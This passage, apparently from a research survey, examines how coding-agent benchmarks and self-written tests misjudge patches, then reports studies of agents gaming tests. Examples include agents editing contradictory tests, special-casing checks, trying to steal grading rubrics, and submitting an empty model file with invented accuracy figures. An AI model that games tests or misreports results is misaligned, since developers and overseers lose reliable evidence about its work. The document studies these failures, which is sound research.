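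The 30% includes tasks whose tests were too weak, so it isn't a rate of wrongly rejected patches. The engineers named weak tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so for 4.1%. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI did not publish its labels, so outsiders can't tell which tasks have which kind of error. A commenter quoted in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* independently audited the whole set and considered 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

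### Names and values the description leaves out

Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, calls this kind of mismatch a specification-oracle gap. The gap exists when passing the tests requires information missing from the task description, such as a constant's name, a file path or the exact text of a message. Ding wrote a program that looks up every name, path and fixed value the tests depend on and checks whether an agent could have known it.

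Ding mainly studied SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded stages of development. In 25 of them, at least one test needed a name or path that the description didn't state and the agent couldn't infer. Among parts of the projects that compile as a unit, those with such a hidden dependency failed in 80.6% of published runs, while comparable parts without one failed in 48.4%.

That comparison alone could mean the affected units were harder. So Ding withheld one hidden name at a time from the reference solution. In 126 of 128 cases the tests no longer compiled, even though the rest of the solution was the developers' own. An agent that got everything right except the name would have failed in the same way.

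Removing the affected tests hardly changed the leaderboard's ranking but shifted scores within projects. The gaps favoured agents that reproduced the names the developers chose, which may have been in an agent's training data. OpenAI saw this when GPT-5.2 worked on a Django task whose tests require an option called `edit_only`. The issue doesn't clearly specify that option, but the model recalled from Django's release notes that it had appeared around version 4.1. Strict tests can therefore reject a correct patch from a model that wasn't trained on the project's later history and accept one from a model that was.

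Tests can reject correct patches over unstated values, just as they can over unstated names. A Django issue reports that a date field crashes when someone submits an enormous year. The hidden test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0", a value the issue doesn't mention. A patch that returns what the user typed, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

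This example comes from *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026), which used two language models to look for tests that would reject some reasonable, correct patch. On tasks with known answers, the method flagged 89% of those whose tests human auditors had found too strict and 4% of those that seemed fine. It then flagged 35% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and 23% of those in SWE-bench Verified, even though three developers had screened every SWE-bench Verified task for this problem.

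To check whether the tests had rejected correct patches, Aggarwal and Hu took 2,186 failed patches from the top 30 submissions. All were for flagged tasks and had failed only the fail-to-pass tests. A model loosened the tests' requirements on details that the issue leaves open, and 61% of the patches then passed. Counting all of these patches as correct would add 33 to 60 solved tasks, out of 500, to each submission.

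But loosening a test can also let wrong patches through. When Aggarwal and Hu loosened tests in the same way on tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed now passed. Most of these patches came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test was right to check. They therefore treat the gain of 33 to 60 tasks as an upper bound.

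### One rejected patch in 27

METR's result looks much more reassuring. Its maintainers also reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the automated grader. They found only one issue (3.7%) where the grader had rejected a valid patch, compared with OpenAI's 59.4% and Aggarwal and Hu's 61%.

OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct patch, while METR counted issues where the tests actually rejected one. An overly strict test does no harm until an agent submits a correct patch and the test rejects it, which can't happen if the agent can't solve the task.

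The patches also came from different sources. OpenAI looked only at tasks that a strong model failed, where strict tests are likely to show up. Aggarwal and Hu used the best submissions. On the 413 tasks where their two models agreed, about three quarters of these submissions' failures were on the 117 flagged tasks. METR did not choose its failed patches at random; they came from a pilot and a later check. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

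METR's standard was also stricter. Its maintainers rejected nearly a third of the reference patches, so they would probably also have rejected some working patches that the tests had wrongly failed. In the main analysis, METR assumed that every patch that failed the tests would also fail review. Correcting for the 3.7% made little difference, but a much higher rate would narrow the 24-point gap.

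As agents improve, overly strict tests cause a larger share of their failures, even if the tests never change. A weak agent fails mostly because its patches are wrong, but once an agent can solve nearly every fair task, most of its remaining failures will be on tasks whose tests reject correct patches.

### Tests written for one fix

The developer who wrote the `get_annotation` test had just written the function and wanted to check that it worked, so they had no reason to consider that someone else might solve the problem with a function of a different name. The SymPy maintainers could read the discussion around the change and knew which three faults it covered, but the benchmark gives an agent only the issue text.

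The same circumstances make the tests too lenient, because a developer who has just written the correct leap-year rule sees little point in testing 2400 as well as 2000. One suite can easily have both faults, for instance by requiring the helper's name and never testing 2400.

Tests written specifically for a benchmark solve part of the problem. Ding compared four more benchmarks and found hidden names or paths in a third or more of the tasks when the descriptions were release notes or summaries written by a language model, but in almost none when people had screened the tasks or written them to go with their tests. It is harder to stop tests from accepting wrong patches. Yao and colleagues refuted 43.5% of the patches that passed DeepSWE's tests, which were written for that benchmark, though the true share of wrong patches may be much lower.

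### What it cost to repair SWE-Bench Pro

Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Automated audits of the instructions, tests and failed attempts flagged 200 tasks, and 23 professional software engineers spent 404 hours checking the flags and making repairs.

| Main defect | Tasks repaired | Tasks discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading set-up or environment | 228 | 19 |
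| Tests require something the instruction doesn't state | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction gives away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests check too little, or only incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

Most repairs to the grading set-up changed the files that control which tests run and how the grader reads the results. When tests checked a requirement that the instruction hadn't stated, the engineers edited the instruction and left the tests alone. One task told the agent to use an application's folder name, so two agents reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". The new instruction says to remove the ".app" ending. If a test depended on how the developers had happened to write their code, the team discarded the task, because explaining the requirement would have given away the solution.

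A second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch then wrote a solution from the edited instruction. The team kept the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This directly checks that a competent person can pass the tests using only what the agent is told, but it takes a lot of work because someone has to solve the task again.

Such edits change what the benchmark measures. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) distinguishes resolving an issue as a user reported it from implementing a specification that someone has since completed. A high score on the second kind of task doesn't show that an agent can work out what a user wants from a vague bug report.

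Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks that remain, so very few of them can still have tests that reject every ordinary correct patch. The repair did much less to stop wrong patches from passing. The engineers did not write new tests for tasks whose tests were weak, and the whole project added only one assertion. When Rajan attacked 100 of the repaired tasks, 23 accepted a wrong patch. One of those patches was for a security option that should block unsafe arguments, and it blocked only the two used in the tests.

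## Whether tests written by the patch's own author add evidence

The tests examined so far came mostly from a project's developers or a benchmark's builders. In an ordinary pull request, the agent that wrote the patch usually writes the new test too. If it misread the bug report, it can make the same mistake in both.

Suppose an agent reads that 2000 should be a leap year and concludes that the century rule itself is the bug. It submits Patch C, which treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year, along with this test:

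```python
def test_century_years():
    assert is_leap(2000) == True
    assert is_leap(2100) == True
```

Like the mistaken reproduction script described earlier, this test fails on both the old function and the correct Patch A, but passes on Patch C. Anyone who checked a calendar when writing the test would have expected `False` for 2100 and caught the mistake.

### What a shared misreading costs

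Bayes' rule shows how much evidence the shared mistake removes. Suppose 60% of incoming patches are correct and correct patches pass 95% of the time. If wrong patches pass an independent test 40% of the time, the chance that a passing patch is correct is

$$\frac{0.6\times0.95}{0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.4}=\frac{0.57}{0.73}\approx78\%$$

If wrong patches pass their own author's test 80% of the time, the denominator grows to 0.89 and the probability that the patch is correct is only 64%. A pass raises that probability by 4 percentage points when the patch's author wrote the test, compared with 18 when someone else did.

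More tests from the same author don't help if they all rest on the same misreading, so passing ten of them would still leave the probability that the patch is correct at 64%. If a patch passes both the author's test and an independent one, and the two tests miss faults independently of each other, the probability is 81%, only 3 points higher than with the independent test alone.

The preceding numbers are invented, but Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured the effect in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They gave short Python tasks from three benchmarks to five language models and collected ten attempts at each task. They kept programs that ran but gave wrong answers, dropped any that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests, and used the hardest remaining fault for each task. Tests that a model wrote after the faulty code exposed 14% of the faults, compared with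 25% for tests written from the task description alone, before any code. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the difference.

So wrong programs passed 86% of the later tests and 75% of the earlier ones. With the other invented numbers unchanged, a pass would raise confidence from 60% to 62% for a later test and 66% for an earlier one. The gap is narrower than in the example, and even the earlier tests were weak, partly because the experiment used only faults that are hard to expose. The experiment also isolates the effect of having seen the faulty code, and a different model or a person might have caught more faults.

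Agents often write their tests after the patch, which is the less favourable order. In *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) traced five repair agents, using models from 2024, through 500 tasks. One agent, MASAI, wrote its tests early, but SWE-agent and OpenHands waited until they had a patch. The agents also frequently failed to write any test that reproduced the reported fault.

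Tests can share their author's mistaken assumption even when their expected values are correct. In *VerifierBench* (2026), agents write verifiers, programs that decide whether a solution to a task is acceptable, and some agents tested their verifiers before submitting them. One verifier treated an omitted optional argument as empty, although the documentation gave it a default value. The agent's tests missed the mistake because every valid solution in them supplied the argument. *VerifierBench* calls this confirmatory self-testing. In the leap-year case, an author who never thinks about multiples of 400 other than 2000 will write Patch B and test it on 2000, 2023 and 2024. Those tests won't expose the fault, although their expected values are all correct.

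### What agents put in their pull requests

Agents increasingly include tests without being forced to. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, examined about 33,600 pull requests by five agents in popular GitHub projects. The share that added or modified a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July.

The January figure covers a single agent, Devin, which still touched tests in only 34% of its pull requests in July. Most of the rise came from OpenAI's Codex, which entered the data in May at 31% and reached 58% in July. By then it supplied more than two thirds of the pull requests. Projects merged pull requests with and without tests at similar rates, except for Devin's, which were merged less often with tests (44%) than without (61%). Pull requests with tests were larger, so the comparison doesn't show what maintainers thought of the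 tests.

Dipongkor and colleagues studied Java and Python pull requests from the same collection. Of those that changed the program's code, 49.6% also changed tests. For merged pull requests in projects they could build, they measured how much diff coverage the agent's tests added by running the test suite with and without the agent's test changes.

| Merged pull requests that changed code and tests | Java | Python |
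|---|---|---|
| Pull requests measured | 64 | 605 |
| Diff coverage without the agent's test changes | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| Diff coverage with them | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| Average gain | 15.6 points | 9.6 points |
| Pull requests with any gain | 35.9% | 22.5% |

A minority of pull requests produced all of the gain. Many of the Java pull requests could not improve because existing tests already ran every changed line. Among the Python pull requests without a gain, only 8% were already fully covered in this way, and about three quarters added tests that ran no further changed lines. Coverage was worst for error handling in both languages, where tests missed more than 80% of the new lines inside blocks that catch errors.

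Diff coverage undercounts good tests for small repairs. If `test_1900` already runs the leap-year function's only line, then `test_2000` adds nothing to diff coverage, even though it is the test that exposes the fault. This may be one reason why the gains were much smaller for bug fixes (5.0 points in Java and 6.6 in Python) than for new features (47.3 and 13.0). It doesn't explain the low Python gains in most cases, because existing tests ran none of the changed lines in 64.8% of all the merged Python pull requests. If an agent's test doesn't run any of the changed lines either, the patch can't make it fail, so a pass is no evidence about the patch.

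Unlike those two studies, *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with people. It covers 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects, of which 18,375 showed traces of an agent's involvement. Across all projects, 60.1% of the ag
 pull requests changed test code, compared with 59.4% of those by people. But projects differ widely in how much they test and how much they use agents. Among pull requests of similar size within the same project, the odds of a test change were 1.65 times as high when an agent took part. In a project where people changed tests in half of their pull requests, that would mean about 62% for agents.

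Agents' pull requests also added tests more often than people's did and modified or deleted them less often, and the tests they added were more likely to contain an oracle. Milanese and colleagues detected no difference in how well tests covered the changed code in the 95 projects they could build. Agents' tests look much like people's on these measures, none of which shows whether the expected values are right.

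### Do agents delete tests?

Dipongkor and colleagues also report that agents deleted 82 Java tests and added only 31. This is compatible with the finding that agents delete tests less often than people do, because the 82 deletions come from at most 41 pull requests, all from the group in which the agent's test changes didn't raise coverage. Deleting a test can't raise coverage, so this group was bound to contain a large share of the deletions. The group also has no human comparison, and one pull request that removes a whole test file could account for dozens of the deletions.

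Haque and colleagues found that 1,983 pull requests in their full sample added tests and 1,500 modified existing ones, but they didn't count deletions. Milanese and colleagues did, in a far larger set. They found that the odds of a pull request deleting any test were 0.51 to 0.77 times as high for agents as for people, depending on what else the pull request changed. This is the better guide to ordinary behaviour, but it covers only merged pull requests, so it leaves out deletions that a maintainer noticed and refused.

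A low deletion rate isn't always a good sign either, because tests for removed features should be deleted. Milanese and colleagues cite an older study of six Java programs, which found that when developers deleted a failing test, it was usually because the code it tested no longer existed.

### Scratch tests and submitted tests

Agents write many tests that never reach a maintainer. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026, not the team that built TestPrune) studied 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. In 3,000 of them, six models each attempted the same 500 tasks with only a brief suggestion to test edge cases. How often a model wrote a test file had little to do with how many tasks it solved. GPT-5.2 wrote one in 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8%, whereas Kimi K2 Thinking wrote one in 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

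They then ran four models again, telling two to write a new test file and two not to write any.

| Model | New instruction | Tasks where the model complied by changing its behaviour | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no test files | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
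| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no test files | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in solved tasks is statistically significant. Kimi used half as many input tokens without its test files, which suggests that much of the testing added little for the tokens it used. But the experiment doesn't show that the files were useless. Both models that stopped writing them solved slightly fewer tasks, and the plausible change for Kimi ranges from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once per task, and agents told not to write test files could still run the project's existing tests or try out a line of code. GPT-5.2's total didn't change, but it solved 27 new tasks and no longer solved 27 others, and some of these changes may be chance.

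The contents of the files help explain the small effect. The five models that wrote enough files to compare used far more statements that print a value than assertions. For tasks it solved with test files, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 such prints and 5 assertions. An agent that prints `is_leap(1900)`, `is_leap(2000)` and `is_leap(2100)` is finding out what the function does. It may not have an expected answer yet, and nothing in the file would fail if the answers were wrong.

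This is a sensible way to use a scratch test. The agent needs it for only a few minutes, can leave it untidy, and should delete it afterwards. A submitted test has other readers, so it must contain the expected answer, run without its author, and still make sense to someone who changes the function in two years. Chen and colleagues' experiment is about scratch tests, because SWE-bench discards agents' tests before grading. Its results don't count against Django's request for a regression test, which is largely meant to check later patches.

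Even when passing a submitted test is weak evidence that the patch is correct, the test shows the maintainer what answer the agent expects. For example, `assert is_leap(2100) == True` shows the agent's mistaken belief that 2100 is a leap year more plainly than `year % 4 == 0` does. The maintainer won't see this if they only check that the tests pass.

### Agents that stop when their tests pass

Scratch tests do harm when an agent treats them as proof that it has finished. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested this with BOBA-Bench, which has 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. An agent handles each request in a new conversation, starting with the code it left after the previous request. Hidden tests check every submission, but the agent doesn't learn the result. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes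 all the hidden tests. Ten agents completed 51% of the chains on average.

The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Submissions whose local tests had passed still failed the hidden tests for their request 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Local tests had passed before 59% of the failed submissions and, these figures imply, before about 61% of the correct ones. Because the two rates are so similar, passing local tests provides almost no evidence that a patch is correct. In the earlier example, it would raise confidence from 60% to about 61%.

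The agent didn't write all of these local tests. In a sample of 184 failures where the agent announced success after its last test run passed, half of those runs used the project's existing suite. A model that re-examined the doubtful failures attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures to hidden tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it, which no self-written test could have anticipated. Even with these caveats, a passing local run isn't a reliable sign that the work is finished.

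An agent may test only the behaviour it is working on and miss what it has broken elsewhere. For example, GPT-5.6 had added three markers to Cleo, a library for building command-line programs, and each marker turned a function into a command. It was next asked to let programmers combine the markers. In a new conversation, the agent saw that the markers had been added only one commit earlier, decided there was no earlier behaviour to preserve, and changed two of them so that they no longer worked alone. It tested the combined form and submitted the patch after 41 tests passed, but two hidden tests for the previous request failed.

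*FeatureArc* (2026) found a similarly weak signal in features that agents build in stages. In task stages where some submissions passed their final self-tests and others failed them, 52.9% of the submissions that passed also passed the hidden tests, compared with 47.9% of those that failed. In the stage right after a failed one, agents write their self-tests around code that is already wrong, and submissions that passed those self-tests passed the hidden tests only 24.5% of the time.

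Outside information worked better, and agents could often repair a mistake once somebody else's test had found it. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed and let them try one repair, average chain completion rose to 59%. For two models, one round of feedback that named the failing tests achieved about as much as three rounds without the names.

Using a second model does not guarantee such a source. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models review finished implementations, half of them wrong. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong ones, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The reviewers' tests failed the wrong version and passed the correct one in only 4% to 19% of matched pairs. These were hard cases, since another agent had submitted each wrong version as finished. The reviewers could also see the finished code, which weakened the tests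 in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment.

### Tests that recognise only one fix

A test written from the bug report avoids that influence, but it can still be a poor check on whether a patch is correct. For *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 agent set-ups write tests for 619 repair tasks, then ran each set of tests on the faulty code, the reference patch and a fixed pool of other agents' patches. The pools contain 82,579 patches in total, about a third of which pass the official tests.

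Lu and colleagues asked whether reproduction tests that fail on the old code and pass on the reference patch also judge other patches correctly.

| Agent's model | Tests fail on old code and pass on reference patch | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Every verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
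| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

The first and last columns are shares of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests accepted the reference patch in 59.3% of tasks, but in more than four fifths of those they misclassified at least one other patch. The last column is very strict, since the average task has 133 patches and misclassifying one fails the whole task. Lu and colleagues also removed easy tasks, so the rates would probably be better on ordinary bug reports.

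The middle columns are more relevant to everyday use. If 60% of patches were correct, a pass on GPT-5.6 Sol's tests would raise that to about 87%, a better result than the independent test gives in the invented example. A failure would lower it only to about 46%. A pass is therefore quite good evidence that a patch is correct, but a failure is weak evidence that it is wrong, because the tests reject half of the correct patches. A high rejection rate for wrong patches is easy to achieve, since a test that fails every patch rejects all the wrong ones.

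GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a test for a bug in the web server Caddy, which failed to start when its `default_bind` setting listed several network addresses. The test failed before the reference patch and passed after it, but it disagreed with the official tests on two other patches. It didn't check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do, so it accepted a patch that they reject. It also required an error when the setting was empty, so it rejected a patch that they accept. The bug report mentions neither the order nor the empty setting, so part of the disagreement is about behavior the report leaves open, and the official tests aren't obviously right about the order.

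Better tests may also lead to better repairs. Lu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on examples of test writing, selected by how well the tests distinguished correct patches from wrong ones. The model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 67.5% to 71.8%. Much of that gain may come from having more training data. With equal amounts of data, the success rate was only 0.8 points higher than when examples were selected using the reference patch alone.

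### When a patch may change an old test

Patch C still fails one test, the project's existing `test_1900`, which expects `False` where Patch C returns `True`. An agent that believes every fourth year is a leap year will conclude that the test is out of date and change it. The agent need not be trying to cheat, because it sees this as the same kind of edit as correcting an old test that wrongly expected `False` for 2000.

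Running the edited tests doesn't separate these two cases, as the table shows.

| Edit to an old test | Edited test on the old function | Edited test on the submitted patch | Legitimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test expected `False` for 2000, now expects `True` (Patch A) | fails | passes | Yes, the bug report asks for this |
| Test for 1900 now expects `True` (Patch C) | fails | passes | No, nobody reported a problem with 1900 |
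| Test for 1900 loses its assertion (Patch C) | passes | passes | No, it now accepts any answer |
| Test for 1900 calls the function by its new name (Patch A) | fails, as the name doesn't exist | passes | Yes, if the project wanted the new name |

One way to judge an edit to a test is to ask whether someone who had read the report and the project's documentation, but not the patch, would have made the same edit. They would have for 2000 but not for 1900. If the only reason for a new expected value is that the patch produces it, the edit hides a fault or, at best, records behaviour that nobody asked for. The edited test should also be strict enough to reject the unwanted old behaviour. Deleting a test is legitimate when the feature has been removed or another test checks the same thing.

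A maintainer can narrow this question by running the original version of every edited or deleted test on the patch. The tests that fail show which behaviours the patch has changed, and each change needs a reason from outside the patch. For Patch C, the only change would be the answer for 1900.

Leaving outdated tests unchanged can also cause damage. BOBA-Bench contains a case from lkml, a Python library that reads and writes a data-modelling language. An earlier request had removed a colon from part of the output, but two visible tests still expected it. Claude Fable 5, working on an unrelated request, found those tests failing and confirmed that they had failed before it started. The tests needed updating, but the agent instead changed the code to put the colon back "so all tests pass", which broke two accepted features. The tests were outdated partly because the benchmark hides the developers'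 updated versions, but real projects have outdated tests too.

Some outdated tests still pass, so coding agents, which look for failures, get no signal to update them. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark by Shang and colleagues (2026) in which three agents repaired failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed without checking the new behaviour.

### What a meaningful requirement would ask for

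An empty test like `test_runs` is enough to satisfy a rule that every patch must change a test file. Django has a stronger rule that the new test must fail on the old code, which excludes such tests as long as the failure comes from an assertion about the reported fault.

The test must then pass on the new code when run the same way. The two results link the test to the patch, but Patch C and its test for 2100 meet both conditions.

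Mutation testing adds a check on how strict the tests are by introducing deliberate faults into the code. At least one test should fail for each fault that changes the function's behaviour. To pass this check, Patch A's author would have to add a test on an ordinary year such as 2023. Patch C could pass it too. Tests that expect `True` for 2000 and 2100 and `False` for 2023 would catch a reversed comparison and a function that always gives the same answer. These tests would show that the code does what its author intended, even though the author was wrong about 2100.

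Checking the code and the test against each other can't reveal that both are wrong. The expected answer has to come from somewhere else, which is a reason to have a separate author write the test. That author could be a person, or an agent in a new conversation that has the bug report and the documentation but not the patch. Konstantinou and colleagues' result suggests that hiding the patch from the test's author matters even when the same model writes both. Using a different model may help further, though two models can still misread an ambiguous report in the same way.

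Failing the separate author's test shouldn't be enough by itself to reject a patch, because the tests in *SWEPatchTest* rejected between a third and well over half of the correct patches for the models in the table. It is better to have someone who knows the project review the failure. If one agent's test expects `True` for 2100 and another's expects `False`, the maintainer can resolve the disagreement by looking up whether 2100 is a leap year, without reading either patch.

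## When and why coding agents game tests

An agent that can write Patch A in a few seconds gains nothing by special-casing the year 2000. On other tasks, agents game tests often enough that researchers have looked for a cause. There are three main explanations. A task may be faulty, so that no patch can pass its tests without gaming them. Training may have rewarded gaming. Or more capable models may game more because they are better at finding shortcuts. All three could be true, but they predict different things. If faulty tasks are the cause, repairing them should end most gaming. If training is the cause, models of similar ability should game at different rates depending on how their developers trained them. If capability is the cause, each generation should game more than the last.

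### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, gave agents tasks that no honest patch could pass. They took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems, and had a language model alter the tests so that they contradicted the task description. A one-off alteration changes a single expected value. In the leap-year example, the bug report would still say that 2000 is a leap year, but the test would require the opposite:

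```python
def test_2000():
    assert is_leap(2000) == False
```

A conflicting alteration keeps the original assertion and adds its opposite, so no ordinary function can satisfy both:

```python
def test_2000():
    assert is_leap(2000) == True
    assert is_leap(2000) == False
```

The agents could read and edit the tests. They were instructed to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that obeys these instructions will fail, so the pass rate measures how often agents game the tests. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues also discarded any altered test that the reference patch or the unrepaired code could pass.

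| Model | Passes on one-off SWE-bench tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% |
| o3 | 39% |

GPT-5 passed 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems, where it worked on a single file without tools.

Impossible tasks lead many agents to game the tests, but the impossibility can't be the whole explanation. Every model faced the same contradictions, yet GPT-5 gamed the tests about twice as often as o3.

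Some of these passes are also less serious than the word "gaming" suggests. In one *ImpossibleBench* case, Claude Sonnet 3.7 correctly repaired a fault in the machine-learning library scikit-learn, then found that an altered test still failed. It worked out that the test's assertion made no sense in Python, reversed it, and mentioned the change in its closing summary. The agent had disobeyed an explicit instruction, but the edited test was right. On a Django task, GPT-5 wrote an object that compares as equal to any string, which leaves bad code in the program. The pass rate counts both cases equally. This matters when comparing models, because Claude models did more than 79% of their gaming on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks by editing tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider mix of methods.

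Agents also encounter contradictory tests outside controlled experiments. OpenAI's audit found serious flaws in at least 16% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's grader hides the tests, which limits what an agent can do about them. But a developer who asks an agent to make a faulty visible test pass puts it in the same position as Zhong and colleagues did.

### Instructions and a way out

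Zhong and colleagues then tried four different prompts on the LiveCodeBench problems. In all four, they told the agent not to modify the tests. In the loosest, they also told it to pass all the tests. In the strictest, they told it not to shape the code around the tests and to stop if a test contradicted the problem description.

| Change | Tasks | Gaming before | Gaming after |
|---|---|---|---|
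| Loose prompt to strictest prompt, GPT-5 | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Loose prompt to strictest prompt, o3 | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | over 85% | 33% |
| Looser prompt to strict prompt, GPT-5 | Conflicting SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Looser prompt to strict prompt, Opus 4.1 | Conflicting SWE-bench | 55% | 50% |
| Permission to stop, GPT-5 | Conflicting SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| Permission to stop, o3 | Conflicting SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |

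The strict prompt worked very well on short problems but much less well on real projects, where permission to stop was more effective, at least for OpenAI's models. Under the normal procedure, an agent that reported a faulty test still had to continue for a fixed number of turns and kept receiving failure messages. With permission to stop, it could submit a phrase asking for human help, which ended the session immediately. The size of the drop in gaming suggests that GPT-5 and o3 had gamed these tests largely because they had no other way to end the failure messages. Opus 4.1's behavior changed much less, so this explanation fits it less well.

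Allowing several submissions, with feedback after each, raised the average gaming rate slightly, from 33% to 38%, although it also raised the pass rate on the unaltered tasks from 80% to 83%.

Hiding the tests cut gaming to nearly zero but also lowered scores on the ordinary tasks. Letting agents read but not edit the tests restored those scores. Read-only access reduced gaming most in models like Opus 4.1, which game tests mainly by editing them, but it can't prevent special-casing.

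METR had much less success with instructions in 2025. Rogero reproduces its results for five versions of a prompt:

| Prompt | Runs with gaming |
|---|---|
| Original | 80% |
| Adds a request to use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Adds "Please do not cheat" | 80% |
| Adds "Please do not reward hack" | 70% |
| Adds that the work will help Alzheimer's researchers and asks for no shortcuts | 70% |

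The rates are all multiples of five, which suggests few runs per prompt. The differences between 70%, 80% and 95% may therefore be due to chance, but none of the requests came close to stopping the behaviour.

The results may differ because METR's additions were mostly general appeals, while the strictest *ImpossibleBench* prompt described the situation and what to do in it. Later work gives this explanation some support. In *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026), telling three open-weight models to construct original solutions sharply reduced their use of version history, published code and remembered fixes, with little effect on their ability to solve the tasks. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), forbidding a specific exploit, or letting the model give up, substantially reduced gaming but did not eliminate it.

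*BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven frontier agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts that they were free to ignore. The agents gamed 57.1% of the runs, often submitting exploits that they had recognised as invalid. Prompts that drew attention to valid methods lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Because the shortcuts were optional, these results are evidence against blaming the gaming on faulty tasks.

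METR's 2026 findings, as Rogero reports them, show that newer models still game tests. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark, in some cases through elaborate efforts to steal the grading rubric. On METR's standard set of software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up, so METR didn't regard the scores as a robust measure of the model's abilities.

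More recent models still differ widely in how often they game tests. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) studied agents whose job was to improve another model's test score. GLM-5.2 gamed the test an average of 1.6 times per run and Kimi K3 0.8 times, almost always by writing training data from the test's questions. Two GPT models gamed it 0.3 and 0.1 times per run, mostly by repeating the same training with different random seeds and keeping the best score. Claude Opus 5 also wrote training data from the test, but far less often than GLM-5.2. The task mattered as much as the model. An automatic check flagged most runs on one test of calling software functions, but no agent gamed the mathematics competition test.

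### Training that rewarded gaming

If models differ this much on the same tasks, their developers must have made them differently. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared 13 models on tasks they could solve honestly, such as cleaning data, searching logs or making a program faster. A program checked the record of each run and flagged exploits even when the final answer was right.

In one task, the agent had to train a small model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script, saw that it never loaded the trained model, and submitted an empty file and invented accuracy figures. In its written reasoning, the agent described this as prioritizing a valid submission when time was short. Among exploits by models whose reasoning was visible, 72% came with an explicit rationale.

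| Model | Runs with an exploit, standard tasks | Runs with an exploit, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The two DeepSeek models make the most useful comparison because they were built from the same base model. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples to imitate and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's gaming rate was higher in all four families of tasks, by between 11.7 and 15.1 points. But all of the training after the base model differed, and V3's examples may have discouraged gaming as much as R1-Zero's rewards encouraged it. Thaman therefore calls the comparison strong evidence of an association and does not claim to have isolated the effect of reinforcement learning.

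Thaman also finds that at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the models more focused on reasoning had higher rates. The Anthropic pair fits this pattern only because Thaman counts Claude 3.7 Sonnet as more focused on reasoning than the later Sonnet 4.5.

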